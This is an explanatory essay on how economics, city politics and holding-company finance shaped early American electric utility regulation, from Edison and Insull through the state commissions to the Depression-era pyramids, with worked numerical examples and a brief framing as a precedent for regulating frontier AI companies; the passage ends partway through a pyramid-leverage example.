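# How Financial Collapse Shaped the Regulation of Early Electric Power, and What It Suggests for Frontier AI

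## What made electric power different from other businesses?

American electric companies are public utilities, which are mostly private businesses that sell an essential service and must by law serve everyone who asks at reasonable, regulated prices. Starting in 1907, states set up commissions to oversee prices and entry into the market, largely with the industry's support. Congress added federal controls in 1935, after several of the great holding companies, which owned local power companies through layers of stock, had collapsed in the Depression. This history is an obvious precedent for what might follow a financial crash among artificial intelligence companies. How good a precedent it is depends partly on the economics of the power business, which were unusual long before the first commission met.

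### Plant before customers

The business began with lighting. Thomas Edison modelled his system on the gas industry, in which one gasworks supplied a whole district through pipes under the street. He planned to use a central station, a power plant that sells current over wires to many customers. According to *Edison and Pearl Street*, on the engineering-history site ETHW, he first proved the idea in London in January 1882 and opened a permanent station on Pearl Street, in New York's financial district, that September. It had six steam-driven dynamos of 27 tons each and nearly 100,000 feet of underground copper, enough for about 7,200 lamps within one square mile. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* reports that after a month the station was lighting roughly 400 lamps for 59 customers.

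The promoters had hoped for quick profits. The Edison Electric Light Co's *Cost Estimate* of January 1882 put a station for one square mile at $434,500 to build and $97,300 a year to run, with yearly receipts of $445,500. On those numbers the plant would pay for itself in about fifteen months. But the company did not bill for current from Pearl Street until early 1883, and the station was not a financial success at first. Large customers could also do without it, and many ran an "isolated plant", a generator in their own basement. The historian Harold Platt told PBS that some owners with a little spare power ran a string of lights across to the neighbours.

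Few industries needed so much equipment for each dollar of sales. Ulmer (1960), in *Trends in Capital Coefficients*, estimated that electric companies in the early 1890s had about $15 of plant for every dollar of yearly output, both in 1929 prices, while manufacturers had less than $1. The electric figure fell to about $10 in the 1900s and $4 in the 1920s. Because electricity was far more expensive in 1890 than in 1929, the ratio in 1890s prices was lower, though still high. According to Hausman (2004), *Personal and Financial Networks in the US Electric Utility Industry*, only the early steam railways came close. A power company had to raise most of the money for its plant before it could sell any electricity, so it could not start small and fund its growth from profits. Investors thought the business risky, and makers of electrical equipment sometimes had to accept a new company's stocks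 and bonds as payment.

### Peaks, scale and the falling price

Electricity was also hard to store. Batteries could help over a short peak, but a company still needed enough plant for the busiest half-hour of the year, and it owed interest on that plant all year. Samuel Insull, once Edison's private secretary, built a career on this fact. In 1892 he took over Chicago Edison, then one of about thirty central-station companies in the city. He explained the company's costs to engineering students at Purdue University in a May 1898 lecture (Scientific American, *The Development Of The Central Station*). The previous winter, its load had peaked for less than half an hour, at about 4:30 p.m. on 20 December. The whole plant was in use for only about 100 of the year's 8,760 hours. Insull told the students that interest on the investment was by far the largest cost of the electricity.

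Some customers therefore cost much more to serve than others. Insull compared them by load factor, a customer's average demand over the year divided by its highest demand. The first two columns below give his figures, as Scientific American printed them. The last column is an illustration that assumes each kilowatt of plant costs $20 a year in interest.

| Customer | Load factor | Interest per kilowatt-hour |
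| --- | --- | --- |
| Office building | 3.7% | 6.2 cents |
| Small shop | 7% | 3.3 cents |
| Large dry goods store | 25% | 0.9 cents |
| All-night restaurant | 48% | 0.5 cents |

Insull assumed that fuel, repairs and general expenses came to the same amount per unit for every customer, which narrowed the gap. Even so, he estimated that a company selling at cost would have to charge its worst customer over four times as much per unit as its best.

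The remedy was to sign up customers whose demand peaked at different times. Offices and homes wanted light in the early evening, and streetcars wanted power during the day, so the same machines could serve both. Insull sold current to the Chicago transit companies at very low rates, and by 1908 they made up two-thirds of his load, according to Cudahy and Henderson's *From Insull to Enron*. A single company with every kind of customer could keep its plant busier than several companies that each had part of the market.

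Electric companies also saved money by growing. Edison's low-voltage current could travel only about a mile before losing too much power, so stations were small and numerous. In the 1890s engineers learned to send alternating current over longer distances at high voltage and convert it near the customer, which let Insull concentrate generation in very large plants. His Harrison Street station of 1894 was by far the largest in the world. Growth also spread fixed costs, such as interest and managers' salaries, over more units of electricity. Companies laid mains along every block with far more capacity than their first customers needed, so the interest per unit started high and fell with each new connection.

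The price of Insull's power fell from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 2.5 cents by 1909, according to a 1987 magazine article that Cudahy and Henderson cite. The 1909 figure looks right, because Gould's *Electric Light and Power* (1946) gives a national average of 2.89 cents in 1907 and 2.48 cents in 1912. The 1892 figure is plausible too, since Insull recalled that companies had struggled to break even on 25 cents in 1881–82.

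But households probably saved less than the drop suggests. Nationally, lighting brought in about 85 per cent of the industry's revenue in 1902 and only 61 per cent in 1917, because companies were selling more power to factories and railways at much lower rates. That shift would have lowered the average even if no customer's rate had changed. Insull did cut his rates repeatedly, so some of the fall was real for everyone, but the sources don't show exactly how much.

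### Natural monopoly

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose a city uses 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A network to serve it costs $60 million a year in interest, upkeep and other fixed charges, and each kilowatt-hour costs another 1 cent, mostly for fuel. With one company, the fixed charges come to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, so power costs 7 cents. If a rival builds a second network down the same streets and takes half the customers, each company must spread its own $60 million over 500 million kilowatt-hours. The fixed charges then come to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and power costs 13 cents, so the city pays $130 million a year instead of $70 million for the same amount of electricity.

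In practice the two companies would have trouble charging 13 cents. Once both networks are built, the next kilowatt-hour costs only 1 cent to supply, so each company can gain by undercutting the other at any price above that. At 5 cents, for example, each sale brings in more than it costs to supply, but neither company covers its fixed charges. This goes on until one of them fails or they merge. The survivor can then charge well above 7 cents, because any newcomer would have to build another network and expect another price war. So competition is wasteful and tends to end in a monopoly, which has no reason to pass its savings on to customers.

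Chicago's gas business went through something similar in the 1880s. *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* (Troesken 1994) describes how a new process, water gas, made plants cheaper to build and drew six new companies into the city between 1881 and 1885. Price wars put one of them under court control and left two others struggling with their debts, and in 1887 the producers combined into a "Gas Trust" to suppress competition. The rest of the history fits the theory less well. New companies kept arriving into the mid-1890s, and the price fell from $2.38 per thousand cubic feet in 1878 to $1.00 in 1897, partly because of better technology. Consumers did rather well during two decades of supposedly ruinous competition, and entry stopped only after the state legislature restricted it in 1897.

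Whether an industry is a natural monopoly depends on its costs and demand at the time, so a natural monopoly can end. In the example above, if sales rose tenfold on the same networks, the extra cost of having two networks would fall from 6 cents to 0.6 cents. When the government broke up the telephone company AT&T in 1984, American regulators believed the local telephone line was a natural monopoly. Jamison (2009), in *Liberalization and Regulation of Telecoms, Electricity, and Gas in the United States*, considers that belief simply mistaken. Economists have also been re-examining whether electricity is a natural monopoly since costs and technology changed in the late 1970s, as the Cato Institute's *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* describes. In the early twentieth century, however, the electric industry did behave as the theory predicts. By 1910 many electric companies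 had consolidated into local monopolies, although Hausman and Neufeld stress that they still had to compete with gas and with isolated plants.

### Businesses "affected with a public interest"

All of this mattered to regulators only because American law allowed states to set private companies' prices. The leading case concerned an Illinois law of 1871 that required large grain warehouses in Chicago to take out a licence and capped their storage charge at 2 cents a bushel for the first thirty days. The firm of Munn & Scott operated without a licence and charged more than the cap, at rates the city's warehouses had agreed among themselves. A court fined the firm $100. It appealed, arguing that the cap took its property without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids.

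The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), by 7–2 according to Oxford University Press. Chief Justice Waite borrowed a phrase from Lord Hale, an English judge who had written two centuries earlier that private property "affected with a public interest" ceases to be purely private. Waite wrote that governments in England and America had long used this principle to cap what ferries, innkeepers and bakers charged. He reasoned that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use until they give up the business.

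This test has no clear limit, because almost any large business affects the community in some way. In *Munn* the justices relied partly on the warehouses' market power, but in 1894, in *Brass v. Stoeser*, they let North Dakota regulate grain elevators that had none, as Jamison recounts. The doctrine let legislatures decide which businesses to regulate. Electric companies were an easy choice because they used public streets and each tended to become the only supplier in its area.

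Unlike a shoe factory, a business on the list must serve anyone willing to pay the regulated price, and it may not favour one customer over another in the same position. Governments often require service to people who are expensive to reach as well, and *Historical Statistics of the United States* gives the example of rural electrification. In exchange, the owners get a fair chance to cover their costs and earn a return on their investment. Insull proposed this bargain to his industry in 1898.

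### How power companies raised money

To run wires along public streets, a company needed a franchise, which was permission from a city or state to run lines and sell service in an area, often for a fixed number of years. Lenders cared about the length of the franchise because they did not want to make a forty-year loan to a company that might lose its franchise after twenty.

Most of the money came from selling securities. A bond is a tradable loan on which the company pays fixed interest and repays the principal on a set date. Preferred stock carries a fixed dividend, which the company can usually skip in a bad year but must pay before it pays other shareholders anything. Common stock is a share in whatever profit is left, normally with a vote on who runs the company. Leverage means financing assets with debt or other fixed claims, which magnifies the owners' gains and losses. If a company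 cannot pay its debts, a court may place it in receivership, putting an outsider, the receiver, in charge of it for the benefit of its creditors.

Leverage magnifies the effect of a change in earnings on common shareholders. Suppose a company has $100 million of plant, paid for with $60 million of bonds at 5 per cent, $20 million of preferred stock at 6 per cent and $20 million of common stock. In a good year the plant earns $7 million after running expenses. The bondholders take $3 million and the preferred shareholders $1.2 million, which leaves $2.8 million for the common shareholders, or 14 per cent on their money. If earnings fall by a fifth, to $5.6 million, the common shareholders get $1.4 million, half as much. At $4.2 million they get nothing. Below $3 million the company cannot cover its bond interest out of earnings and could well end up in receivership, even though its plant still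 runs normally. Holding companies later stacked several layers of this kind of financing on top of one another.

### The AI companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings that a computer adjusts during training on huge quantities of text, images and code. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains these models and sells access to them. A compute provider, such as Microsoft, Amazon or CoreWeave, owns or rents out the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run their models. Some companies, such as Google, do both. A developer pays for training before it can sell anything, then pays for computing time on every answer the model produces.

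## Did state utility commissions grow out of financial failure?

State utility commissions mostly did not grow out of financial failure. Power companies did fail in the 1880s and 1890s, and advocates of regulation pointed to the waste, but no crash set off the laws. Massachusetts began regulating electric companies in 1887. The next state to set up a lasting commission for them was New York in 1905, twelve years after a deep depression began. In July 1907, three months before that year's banking panic, Wisconsin passed the law that became the usual model. Electric power was growing fast at the time. *The Origins of Political Electricity* (Bradley 1996) reports that the industry's output nearly quadrupled between the turn of the century and 1910.

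Much of the pressure for commissions came from the companies. Their leaders wanted cheaper capital and protection from rivals, and had come to fear city governments more than state regulation.

### Competition by franchise

American cities at first tried to control power companies by granting overlapping franchises, so that rivals would hold each other's prices down. According to the Cato Institute history, some councils granted too many and ended up with torn-up streets, useless poles and bankrupt companies.

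Mergers often followed. In Chicago, Insull bought one large competitor soon after he arrived in 1892 and another, bigger than his own company, early in 1893. But these purchases gave him no lasting security, because the council could license new rivals at any time. According to Bradley, some 45 firms still had the legal right to sell electricity in Chicago in 1907, although Insull by then controlled nearly the whole market.

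Short franchises also made long-term borrowing difficult and expensive. Cudahy and Henderson describe how this hurt Charles Yerkes, who owned much of Chicago's streetcar system. Illinois law limited franchises to twenty years, and Yerkes had assembled his network from small companies whose franchises expired at different times, so some part of it came up for renewal every few years. This exposed him to demands for bribes and kept him from selling long-term bonds. In 1897 he asked the state legislature to extend all streetcar and elevated-railway franchises for fifty years and to put the companies under a state commission. The bill failed after a journalist wrote that Yerkes had set aside half a million dollars to bribe state officials.

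The legislature instead let city councils grant franchises of up to fifty years. Chicago politicians asked Insull what he would pay them not to license a competitor. When he refused, the council gave a fifty-year franchise to a shell company, Commonwealth Electric, presumably expecting him to buy it at a high price. But Insull had quietly obtained exclusive rights to buy from every American maker of electrical equipment, so the new company could not get a generator. Insull bought the company within four months for $50,000. The legislature repealed the fifty-year law in 1898, which left him with the only electric franchise in Illinois that ran for more than twenty years.

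### City politics

Other companies paid bribes. Troesken (2006), in *Regime Change and Corruption. A History of Public Utility Regulation*, collects cases from the gas, water and streetcar businesses, which depended on the same councils as electricity did. In St. Louis in 1898, a streetcar promoter paid about $250,000 in bribes for a franchise. In San Francisco in 1906, fifteen of the city's sixteen supervisors took money from the gas company to set its price at 85 cents per thousand cubic feet, after winning election on a promise of 75 cents.

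The companies also had to worry about city regulation. In the decade after 1900, ten states let their cities set gas and electric rates without a company's consent once its franchise had expired. Illinois gave Chicago the same power over gas rates in 1905. A few years later Carter Harrison was elected mayor after promising to cut the gas price from 85 cents to 70. The city hired an expert, who concluded that anything below 77 cents would deny the companies a reasonable return. The city fired him and paid a second expert five times as much, and he recommended 70 cents. It took the companies nearly two decades to win in court.

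Cities could also run their own electric plants. They owned about 400 in 1896 and more than 1,250 a decade later, according to Cudahy and Henderson, and tax-exempt bonds let them borrow cheaply to build more. Most of these plants were in small towns. According to McGuire and Granovetter's *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure* (1999), municipal plants accounted for 27 per cent of generating facilities in 1907 but only 8 per cent of sales. However, larger cities, including New York, Chicago and Detroit, had also considered public ownership, and the American Federation of Labor had endorsed it.

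A town with its own plant also gave its neighbours a price to compare with their own. McGuire and Granovetter write that nearly all studies of the years before 1905 found public plants cheaper than private ones, with service at least as good. Bradley, a free-market critic of regulation, replies that public plants paid little or no tax, so their low rates weren't evidence of efficiency. Whether or not the low rates reflected efficiency, the comparison was awkward for private companies.

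### Insull's bargain

Insull had proposed a solution in June 1898, in his address as president of the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body. One company would have the exclusive right to serve each territory, and in return a public body would fix its charges at cost plus a reasonable profit. To deter abuse of the monopoly, the public would keep the right to buy the plant, but only at fair value, so that investors would not lose their money.

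His argument was mainly about the cost of capital. Competition "frightens the investor", he told the delegates, and companies then have to pay a very high price for money. Since interest was the largest cost of electricity, he expected safer franchises to lead to lower rates. He doubted elected city officials could be trusted with the job, because they would be tempted to use electricity prices to fill the city treasury. He also seems to have cared more about exclusivity than private ownership, since Bradley notes that Insull preferred city ownership to competing franchises if regulation failed.

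The idea wasn't entirely new. McGuire and Granovetter found that a smaller association of Edison companies had discussed the Massachusetts commission in 1893 and circulated sample bills. New Jersey passed one, but its commission collapsed in scandal. Insull's audience in 1898 was unenthusiastic because most executives thought a regulator with power over their rates was as much of a threat as a competitor. The committee he appointed made little progress for several years.

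The growth of city-owned plants changed their minds. In 1907 the association adopted a report from its Public Policy Committee, on which Insull sat, recommending regulation by state commissions. The commissions would be appointed in a way that kept them as free as possible from local politics. They would control franchises, prevent unreasonable or discriminatory rates, impose a uniform system of accounts and make the companies' affairs public. The committee warned that the alternative was public ownership.

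### The civic study and the Wisconsin law

The National Civic Federation, an apparently neutral body of business leaders, trade unionists, academics and officials, reached much the same conclusion that year. Between 1905 and 1907 it compared public and private utilities in the United States and Britain. Its three-volume report recommended that utilities, whoever owned them, should be legal monopolies under public regulation.

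The study was less neutral than it looked. McGuire and Granovetter went through the federation's correspondence and concluded that its organisers and a circle of executives around Insull had tilted it towards private ownership and state regulation:

- The organisers left out officials of big-city public lighting plants, farmers and people from the western states, where public plants were important.
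- An executive of United Gas Improvement, a company with a stake in private utilities, chose and hired the expert staff.
- Public plants gave the investigators detailed accounts. Private companies refused to open their books and supplied only totals, which nobody could check.
- The experts added franchise fees and property taxes to the costs of public plants, although those plants did not owe them.

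This is good evidence of bias in the study's design, because much of it comes from private letters, but it is weaker evidence of a plot. McGuire and Granovetter found little sign that power executives had started the study, and they describe the bias as building up over many separate decisions. The investigators also came out in favour of public systems in Britain, which would be unlikely if the inquiry had been fully rigged.

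John R. Commons, a University of Wisconsin economist and one of the study's investigators, drafted the Wisconsin law of 1907, which extended the powers of the state's railroad commission to electric companies. The law made Insull's bargain workable. Existing franchises became "indeterminate", meaning they had no expiry date and a city could end one only by buying the plant. This removed the main obstacle to selling long-term bonds. A new company needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" from the commission, which could refuse one if the territory already had adequate service. The commission also regulated rates and service and controlled the companies' issues of stocks and bonds.

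The market for city bonds weakened at about this time, which made public ownership much more expensive. Cudahy and Henderson report that many reform-minded politicians then settled for regulation. This is the clearest case of financial trouble helping to bring about the commissions, though the trouble was in the credit of cities rather than power companies.

Other states followed quickly. Bradley counts 33 commissions with authority over electricity by 1915, including the District of Columbia's, and by 1940 only eight states had none. The idea was familiar because about thirty states already had railroad commissions, though most were weak. It also suited the Progressive Era, when many Americans wanted experts to replace city political machines. Lyon and Wilson (2012) point out in *Capture or contract?* that states began regulating insurance and securities in the same years. This broader growth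 in regulation makes it hard to credit the power industry alone for the commissions.

Technology also made state regulation more practical than city regulation. Lyon and Wilson infer from the census that by 1917 a power company had to generate at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year to reach the lowest unit cost, which was far more than a typical city used. Without state regulation, a company serving dozens of towns would have had to negotiate with each one.

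### How a commission sets a price

The method that the commissions adopted is called rate-of-return regulation. The commission works out how much revenue the company needs and then sets prices to produce it:

revenue = operating costs + (allowed return × invested capital)

Suppose a company spends $12 million a year on fuel, wages, repairs and other running costs, and has $100 million invested in its plant. The commission allows a return of 8 per cent on that investment, a rate Troesken gives as typical. The company then needs $12 million plus $8 million, or $20 million, in revenue a year. If it expects to sell 800 million kilowatt-hours, the average price is 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

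The same example illustrates Insull's argument about capital. If exclusive territory made investors willing to accept 6 per cent, the company would need only $18 million, and the price would fall 10 per cent, to 2.25 cents, with no change in the plant or staff.

The 8 per cent return is not guaranteed. If sales are below 800 million kilowatt-hours, the company earns less until the commission approves a higher price. If better generators cut running costs to $11 million and the price stays at 2.5 cents, it earns 9 per cent until someone asks for a review. Costs in this industry fell for decades, so companies often benefited when commissions were slow to review prices.

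Under the formula, a company also gains by overstating its invested capital. If it persuades the commission that its $100 million plant is worth $120 million, the allowed revenue rises to $21.6 million and the price to 2.7 cents, although nothing has been built. A company can profit from building unnecessary plant as well. If it can raise money at 6 per cent and the commission allows 8, every extra $10 million of plant earns the owners $200,000 a year more than it costs to finance. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962. A commission can counter it by checking valuations and refusing to count wasteful projects, but that takes accountants and engineers who can match the company's.

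### Capture or contract?

Historians largely agree that the industry came to support the commissions, but they disagree about why. On one view, the companies wanted monopoly profits and got regulators who would protect them, which economists call regulatory capture. The other view treats a commission as a kind of long-term contract that stops the company from exploiting its customers and stops politicians from exploiting the company once it has made investments it can't recover.

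George Stigler and Claire Friedland began the statistical work in 1962, when they compared electricity rates in states with and without commissions and found no significant difference. But cities in the states without commissions still regulated utilities by controlling franchises and sometimes rates. Friedland later found that the paper had understated the effect on prices by a factor of about ten, although the result was still only marginally significant.

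Jarrell (1978), in *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry*, used census figures to compare states that adopted regulation between 1912 and 1917 with states that adopted it later. In 1912, prices in the early states were 46 per cent lower than in the later states, gross profits were 38 per cent lower and output was 23 per cent higher. If the purpose of regulation had been to restrain monopolies, the states with high prices should have adopted it first. The Cato Institute history, which gives slightly different figures, adds that the gap remained after Jarrell corrected for differences in demand and costs. After regulation, prices in the early states rose by about 25 per cent and profits by 40 per cent. Jarrell concluded that companies facing strong competition had sought state regulation to escape that competition.

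The 25 per cent price rise is probably best read as a rise relative to other states, because the average American price fell by about a fifth between 1912 and 1917, and Lyon and Wilson describe Jarrell's result as a slower fall in the regulated states. Some of the rise might have happened without a commission, since the earlier low prices may have come from price wars that could not last. A higher price also doesn't settle the argument, because a company that had been earning too little to attract investors would need one too.

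Bradley makes a simpler objection to the public-interest story. If one company could supply a city more cheaply than two, he argues, it should have been able to beat its rivals without a law against them. This is a fair challenge to Insull, who had done well against competitors in Chicago. But it overlooks firms that entered the market to be bought out by the incumbent. Bradley himself cites a dummy company that a promoter formed to make Insull buy its franchise. Even if a single network is the cheapest arrangement, it can still be vulnerable to such firms.

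In *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation* (2002), William Hausman and John Neufeld tested Insull's explanation and argued that executives accepted regulation because they expected it to make borrowing cheaper. Using data on individual companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919, they estimated that companies paid only slightly less to borrow in states with commissions. They also found that output was higher in regulated states, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme to restrict supply. Insull seems to have been right that regulation lowered borrowing costs, but too hopeful about how much.

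Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, shifted attention from the price of capital to its safety. The company in the example above needs 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to pay its investors, but only 1.5 cents to cover its running costs. Because it can't dig up its cables and use them elsewhere, it would keep operating even at 1.6 cents. A city council could therefore force the price down, or demand bribes for leaving it alone, and take almost all of the $8 million a year that the company owes its investors. Economists call that money a quasi-rent, and it grows with the amount of plant a company has already built.

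If companies wanted protection from this, states with more plant should have adopted commissions sooner. Neufeld tested the idea with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state without a commission will adopt one in a given year. States with more generating capacity per person did adopt earlier, and he found that protecting investment explained the data better than pursuing monopoly profit. Christopher Knittel had used a similar method in 2006. Like Jarrell, he found that states with low prices adopted early, but so did states with capacity shortages and few electrified homes, where politicians had reason to want more investment.

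Lyon and Wilson then asked whether the investment happened. They reasoned that a commission that protected investors should have led companies to build more, while one that protected monopolies should have led them to sell less at a higher price and build less. Using the electrical censuses taken every five years from 1902 to 1937, they measured how much private generating capacity grew in each state between censuses. They controlled for the growth of cities and manufacturing, the capacity a state already had, and how heavily companies used it. They assumed that a commission took three years to have any effect.

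In the simplest comparison between states, regulation made almost no difference. Comparing each state with itself over time, capacity grew 46 percentage points less per five years under a commission, against an average of 120 per cent in states without one. That estimate is only weakly significant, but the result was firmer when the effect was allowed to vary with urban population growth, and most of the slowdown was in fast-growing states. On these estimates, private capacity in 1937 would have been 75 per cent higher in the average regulated state without regulation, 195 per cent higher in California and 2 per cent higher in New Hampshire.

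Lyon and Wilson take this as support for capture, but fewer generators need not mean less electricity. Competing companies had built duplicate plant, which a single company serving a mix of customers did not need. Lyon and Wilson also found that output growth slowed, which is a good answer to this objection. But that conflicts with Hausman and Neufeld's finding that regulated states produced more, and the two have not been reconciled.

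The studies are partly about different things. Neufeld and Knittel explain why states adopted commissions, while Lyon and Wilson measure what happened afterwards and suggest that states may have expected more investment and not received it. Insull's experience with commissions was mixed. In 1917 he noted with satisfaction that commissions around the country had approved about 90 per cent of requests for higher rates, but within two years he was warning of a crisis in Illinois regulation.

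Troesken's history of the Chicago gas business supports a middle position. He argues that the gas companies there would have preferred no rate regulation at all, but asked for a state commission because they feared the city more. City governments and consumers also influenced the laws, which he describes as a compromise. In *Why Regulate Utilities?*, he warns against treating a company's support for a law as proof that the law is bad for the public. He thinks early commissions kept rates well below monopoly levels without ruining the companies, but came to favor the industry over time. In his view, a change of regime only changes the type of corruption, from bribes for franchises to regulators who are too close to the companies they oversee.

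One obvious way for companies to benefit from that closeness was through the invested capital in the formula. In a second study, published in 1979, Jarrell found that companies under state commissions had abnormally high book values and argued that they had used their influence to get their assets revalued upwards. Such figures were already hard to check when a company and its owners were in the same state. Checking them became much harder once the owners were holding companies in other states, which the commissions had no power to regulate.

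## Why did the electric holding companies collapse?

The electric holding companies that failed in the Depression had promised fixed payments to several layers of investors, all from the profits of the same power companies. When those profits slipped, little remained for the companies at the top. The best-known group, Samuel Insull's, had also borrowed from banks against its own shares, and when the stock market fell, those banks gained control of it. Most of the power companies at the bottom kept running and earning money.

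### What holding companies offered

In a typical American group of companies, the parent owns all of each company below it, and outside investors hold shares only in the parent. *The Corporate Pyramid Fable* (Bank and Cheffins, 2010) contrasts this with a pyramid, in which each company owns a controlling stake in the next one down and outside investors own the rest. Whoever controls the top company can then direct far more property than they have paid for. The paper concludes that utilities were the only American industry to use pyramids extensively before the mid-1930s.

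Small power companies had good reasons to join a larger group. American generating capacity almost doubled between 1922 and 1930, from 22 million to 43 million kilowatts, and many local firms could not pay for their part of the expansion. Cudahy and Henderson report that James Bonbright, a professor and one of the holding companies' leading critics, still credited them with real advantages. A holding company could raise money on better terms than a small-town plant, plan a network around engineering needs instead of town boundaries, and employ specialists whom no single small company could have kept busy.

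Insull set up Middle West Utilities in 1912 to buy power companies outside Chicago. It began by selling $4.5 million of preferred and common stock to the public, and its first companies served 140 small towns in southern Indiana. Five years later it served 400 communities in thirteen states. By the mid-1920s Insull's holding companies accounted for about an eighth of the country's electricity and gas output. Insull's biographer, Forrest McDonald, wrote that Middle West met its interest and preferred dividends but paid its common shareholders only occasionally, and "would always be better at building utilities than at making money".

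Much of the money came from people of modest means. During the First World War Insull led the Illinois defence council, which used high-pressure methods to sell more than $1.3 billion of government war bonds. Afterwards he used the same methods to sell utility securities to his customers and employees. According to his publicist, the number of people in Illinois who owned utility securities rose from 50,000 in 1919 to nearly 500,000 in 1921. Most of the stock carried no vote. Insull hoped that customers who owned it would oppose politicians who attacked the utilities, and he preferred a thousand small investors to four large ones who could give him orders.

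Salesmen for the holding companies told buyers that "if the light shines, you know your money is safe". This was fair advice about the bonds of a local power company, which earned money whenever the lights were on, but bad advice about a holding company's securities, because other investors had to be paid from that money first.

Promoters soon found they could make more from selling securities than from selling electricity. Between 1922 and 1927, the number of operating companies fell from 6,355 to 4,409, while the number of holding companies rose from 102 to 180. The holding companies bid against each other for operating companies, and Bonbright thought some of the prices so high that only extortionate electric rates could have justified them. Samuel Ferguson, president of the Hartford Electric company, warned in a trade magazine in March 1926 that the main danger was to investors, because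 speculators could buy power companies at high prices, put them into a holding company, sell its securities to the public for even more, and get out before the bubble burst.

### Outside the commissions' reach

State commissions regulated local power companies, but a company that only owned a utility's shares was not legally a utility, and so was not "affected with a public interest" in the sense of *Munn v. Illinois*. A commission could set the local company's prices and inspect its accounts, but it had no authority over how much the parent borrowed or paid in dividends. Federal regulators had little authority either. The Federal Power Commission, which Congress created in 1920, mainly licensed hydroelectric dams.

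The U.S. Supreme Court's *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company* (1927) opened another gap in regulation. In 1917 the Narragansett company of Providence, Rhode Island, had agreed to supply electricity to the Attleboro company in Massachusetts for twenty years at a special rate. Attleboro then dismantled its own power station. Generating costs rose, and in 1924 Narragansett applied for a higher rate. The Rhode Island commission approved it after finding that Narragansett was losing money on the contract, which threatened service to its other customers. Attleboro challenged the increase in court.

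The justices ruled for Attleboro. In earlier gas cases they had let a state regulate retail sales to its own consumers even when the gas came from another state. But this was a wholesale sale across a state line, and they held that a state order fixing the price placed a "direct burden" on interstate commerce, which the Constitution does not allow. They also reasoned that if Rhode Island could raise the price to help its consumers, Massachusetts could lower it to help its own. Only Congress could therefore set the price, and it had passed no law on the subject.

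Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. Narragansett had more than 70,000 customers in Rhode Island and sold less than 3 per cent of its electricity to Attleboro, so he considered the problem essentially local. He did not accept that Congress's silence meant the company should be free from regulation.

The ruling helped any group that owned a generating company in one state and a distributor in the next, because the group could set the wholesale price between them and neither state's commission could change it. Cudahy and Henderson cite a federal appeals court that wrote in 1968 that abuses had become "flagrant" behind the shield of *Attleboro*. But the case probably explains less than this suggests, because the holding companies had been growing for fifteen years by 1927, and the practices that federal investigators criticised most did not depend on sending power across a state line.

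### Fees, loans and paper profits

A federal inquiry described those practices between 1928 and 1935. *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a study by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, summarises the inquiry's findings.

One practice of the holding companies was to overcharge local companies for engineering, construction, accounting and management, sometimes at a profit of between 50 and more than 300 per cent of cost. Suppose a parent spends $1 million on engineering for a local company and bills it $3 million. The local company records $3 million of operating costs. If the state commission accepts the figure, it sets electricity prices high enough to cover it, and the parent earns $2 million on top of the return the commission allows on the plant. To object, the commission would need to know what the work cost, which is recorded in the parent's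 books.

Holding companies also inflated the value of their assets. The investigators found that the books of 151 companies overstated capital assets by a total of $1.4 billion. One method was to sell a property to another company in the same group for more than its market value and record the difference as profit. No money had come in from outside, but the profit could justify a dividend, and the higher value could support a new issue of securities. Where a state commission accepted the higher value in setting rates, customers also paid more for electricity.

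A local company with cash in the bank would also lend it to its parent, sometimes when the local company needed the money for its own lines. It could hardly refuse, and its bondholders and customers bore part of the risk that the parent would not repay.

Dividends paid in shares produced income that existed only on paper. Suppose a holding company owns a million shares in a power company, each worth $100, and the power company issues one new share for every ten. Every shareholder receives the same proportion of new shares, so the holding company still owns the same fraction of the same business and has received no cash. But if it records its 100,000 new shares at the old market price, it reports $10 million of income. In 1929 an independent auditor concluded that Insull's companies were overstating their profits by counting stock dividends at market value. Insull replied that the auditor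 should have spoken to him before ruling on the matter, and after a discussion, Insull's view prevailed. This way of counting was especially dangerous in a boom, because a rising share price raised reported income, which then made the shares look like a better investment.

The industry answered its critics by pointing to the low price of electricity. In February 1931 Martin Insull, Samuel's brother and the president of Middle West, debated Bonbright in a trade magazine over whether to regulate holding companies. In his article for *Public Utilities Fortnightly*, he estimated that the average household paid less than 8½ cents a day, "the price of a cigar", and thought the fuss absurd. These low bills are good evidence that the companies had not made electricity unaffordable, but weaker evidence that customers were getting a fair deal, because the cost of generating power had been falling for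 decades. The SEC's staff concluded that heavy debt and unfair dealings within the groups tended to prevent the local companies from cutting their rates. Bonbright judged in 1940 that unsound finance had roughly cancelled out the holding companies' advantages over small independent firms.

### A pyramid in numbers

The financial structure would have been fragile even if every fee and valuation had been honest. The following example illustrates this with invented round numbers.

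An operating company has $100 million of assets and earns $8 million a year, from revenue of $20 million less running costs of $12 million. It is financed in the same proportions as the earlier leverage example, with $60 million of bonds at 5 per cent, $20 million of preferred stock at 6 per cent and $20 million of common stock. The bondholders receive $3 million and the preferred shareholders $1.2 million, leaving $3.8 million for the common stock.

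A holding company now buys all of that common stock for $40 million, twice its book value. It raises the money in the same proportions, with $24 million of bonds, $8 million of preferred stock and $8 million of common. Its only income is the $3.8 million from that stock. It pays $1.2 million in interest and $0.48 million in preferred dividends, which leaves $2.12 million for its own common stockholders.

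A second holding company buys the first one's common stock for $16 million, again twice its book value. It raises the money by selling $9.6 million of bonds, $3.2 million of preferred stock and $3.2 million of common stock. After paying its own bondholders and preferred shareholders, it has about $1.45 million left for the common shareholders, a return of 45 per cent on their $3.2 million investment. That investment also gives them control of a business with $100 million of assets.

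Suppose revenue falls by 6 per cent, or $1.2 million, and costs stay the same. Investors with fixed claims at all three levels still expect full payment, so the whole $1.2 million comes out of the income of the common stock at the top.

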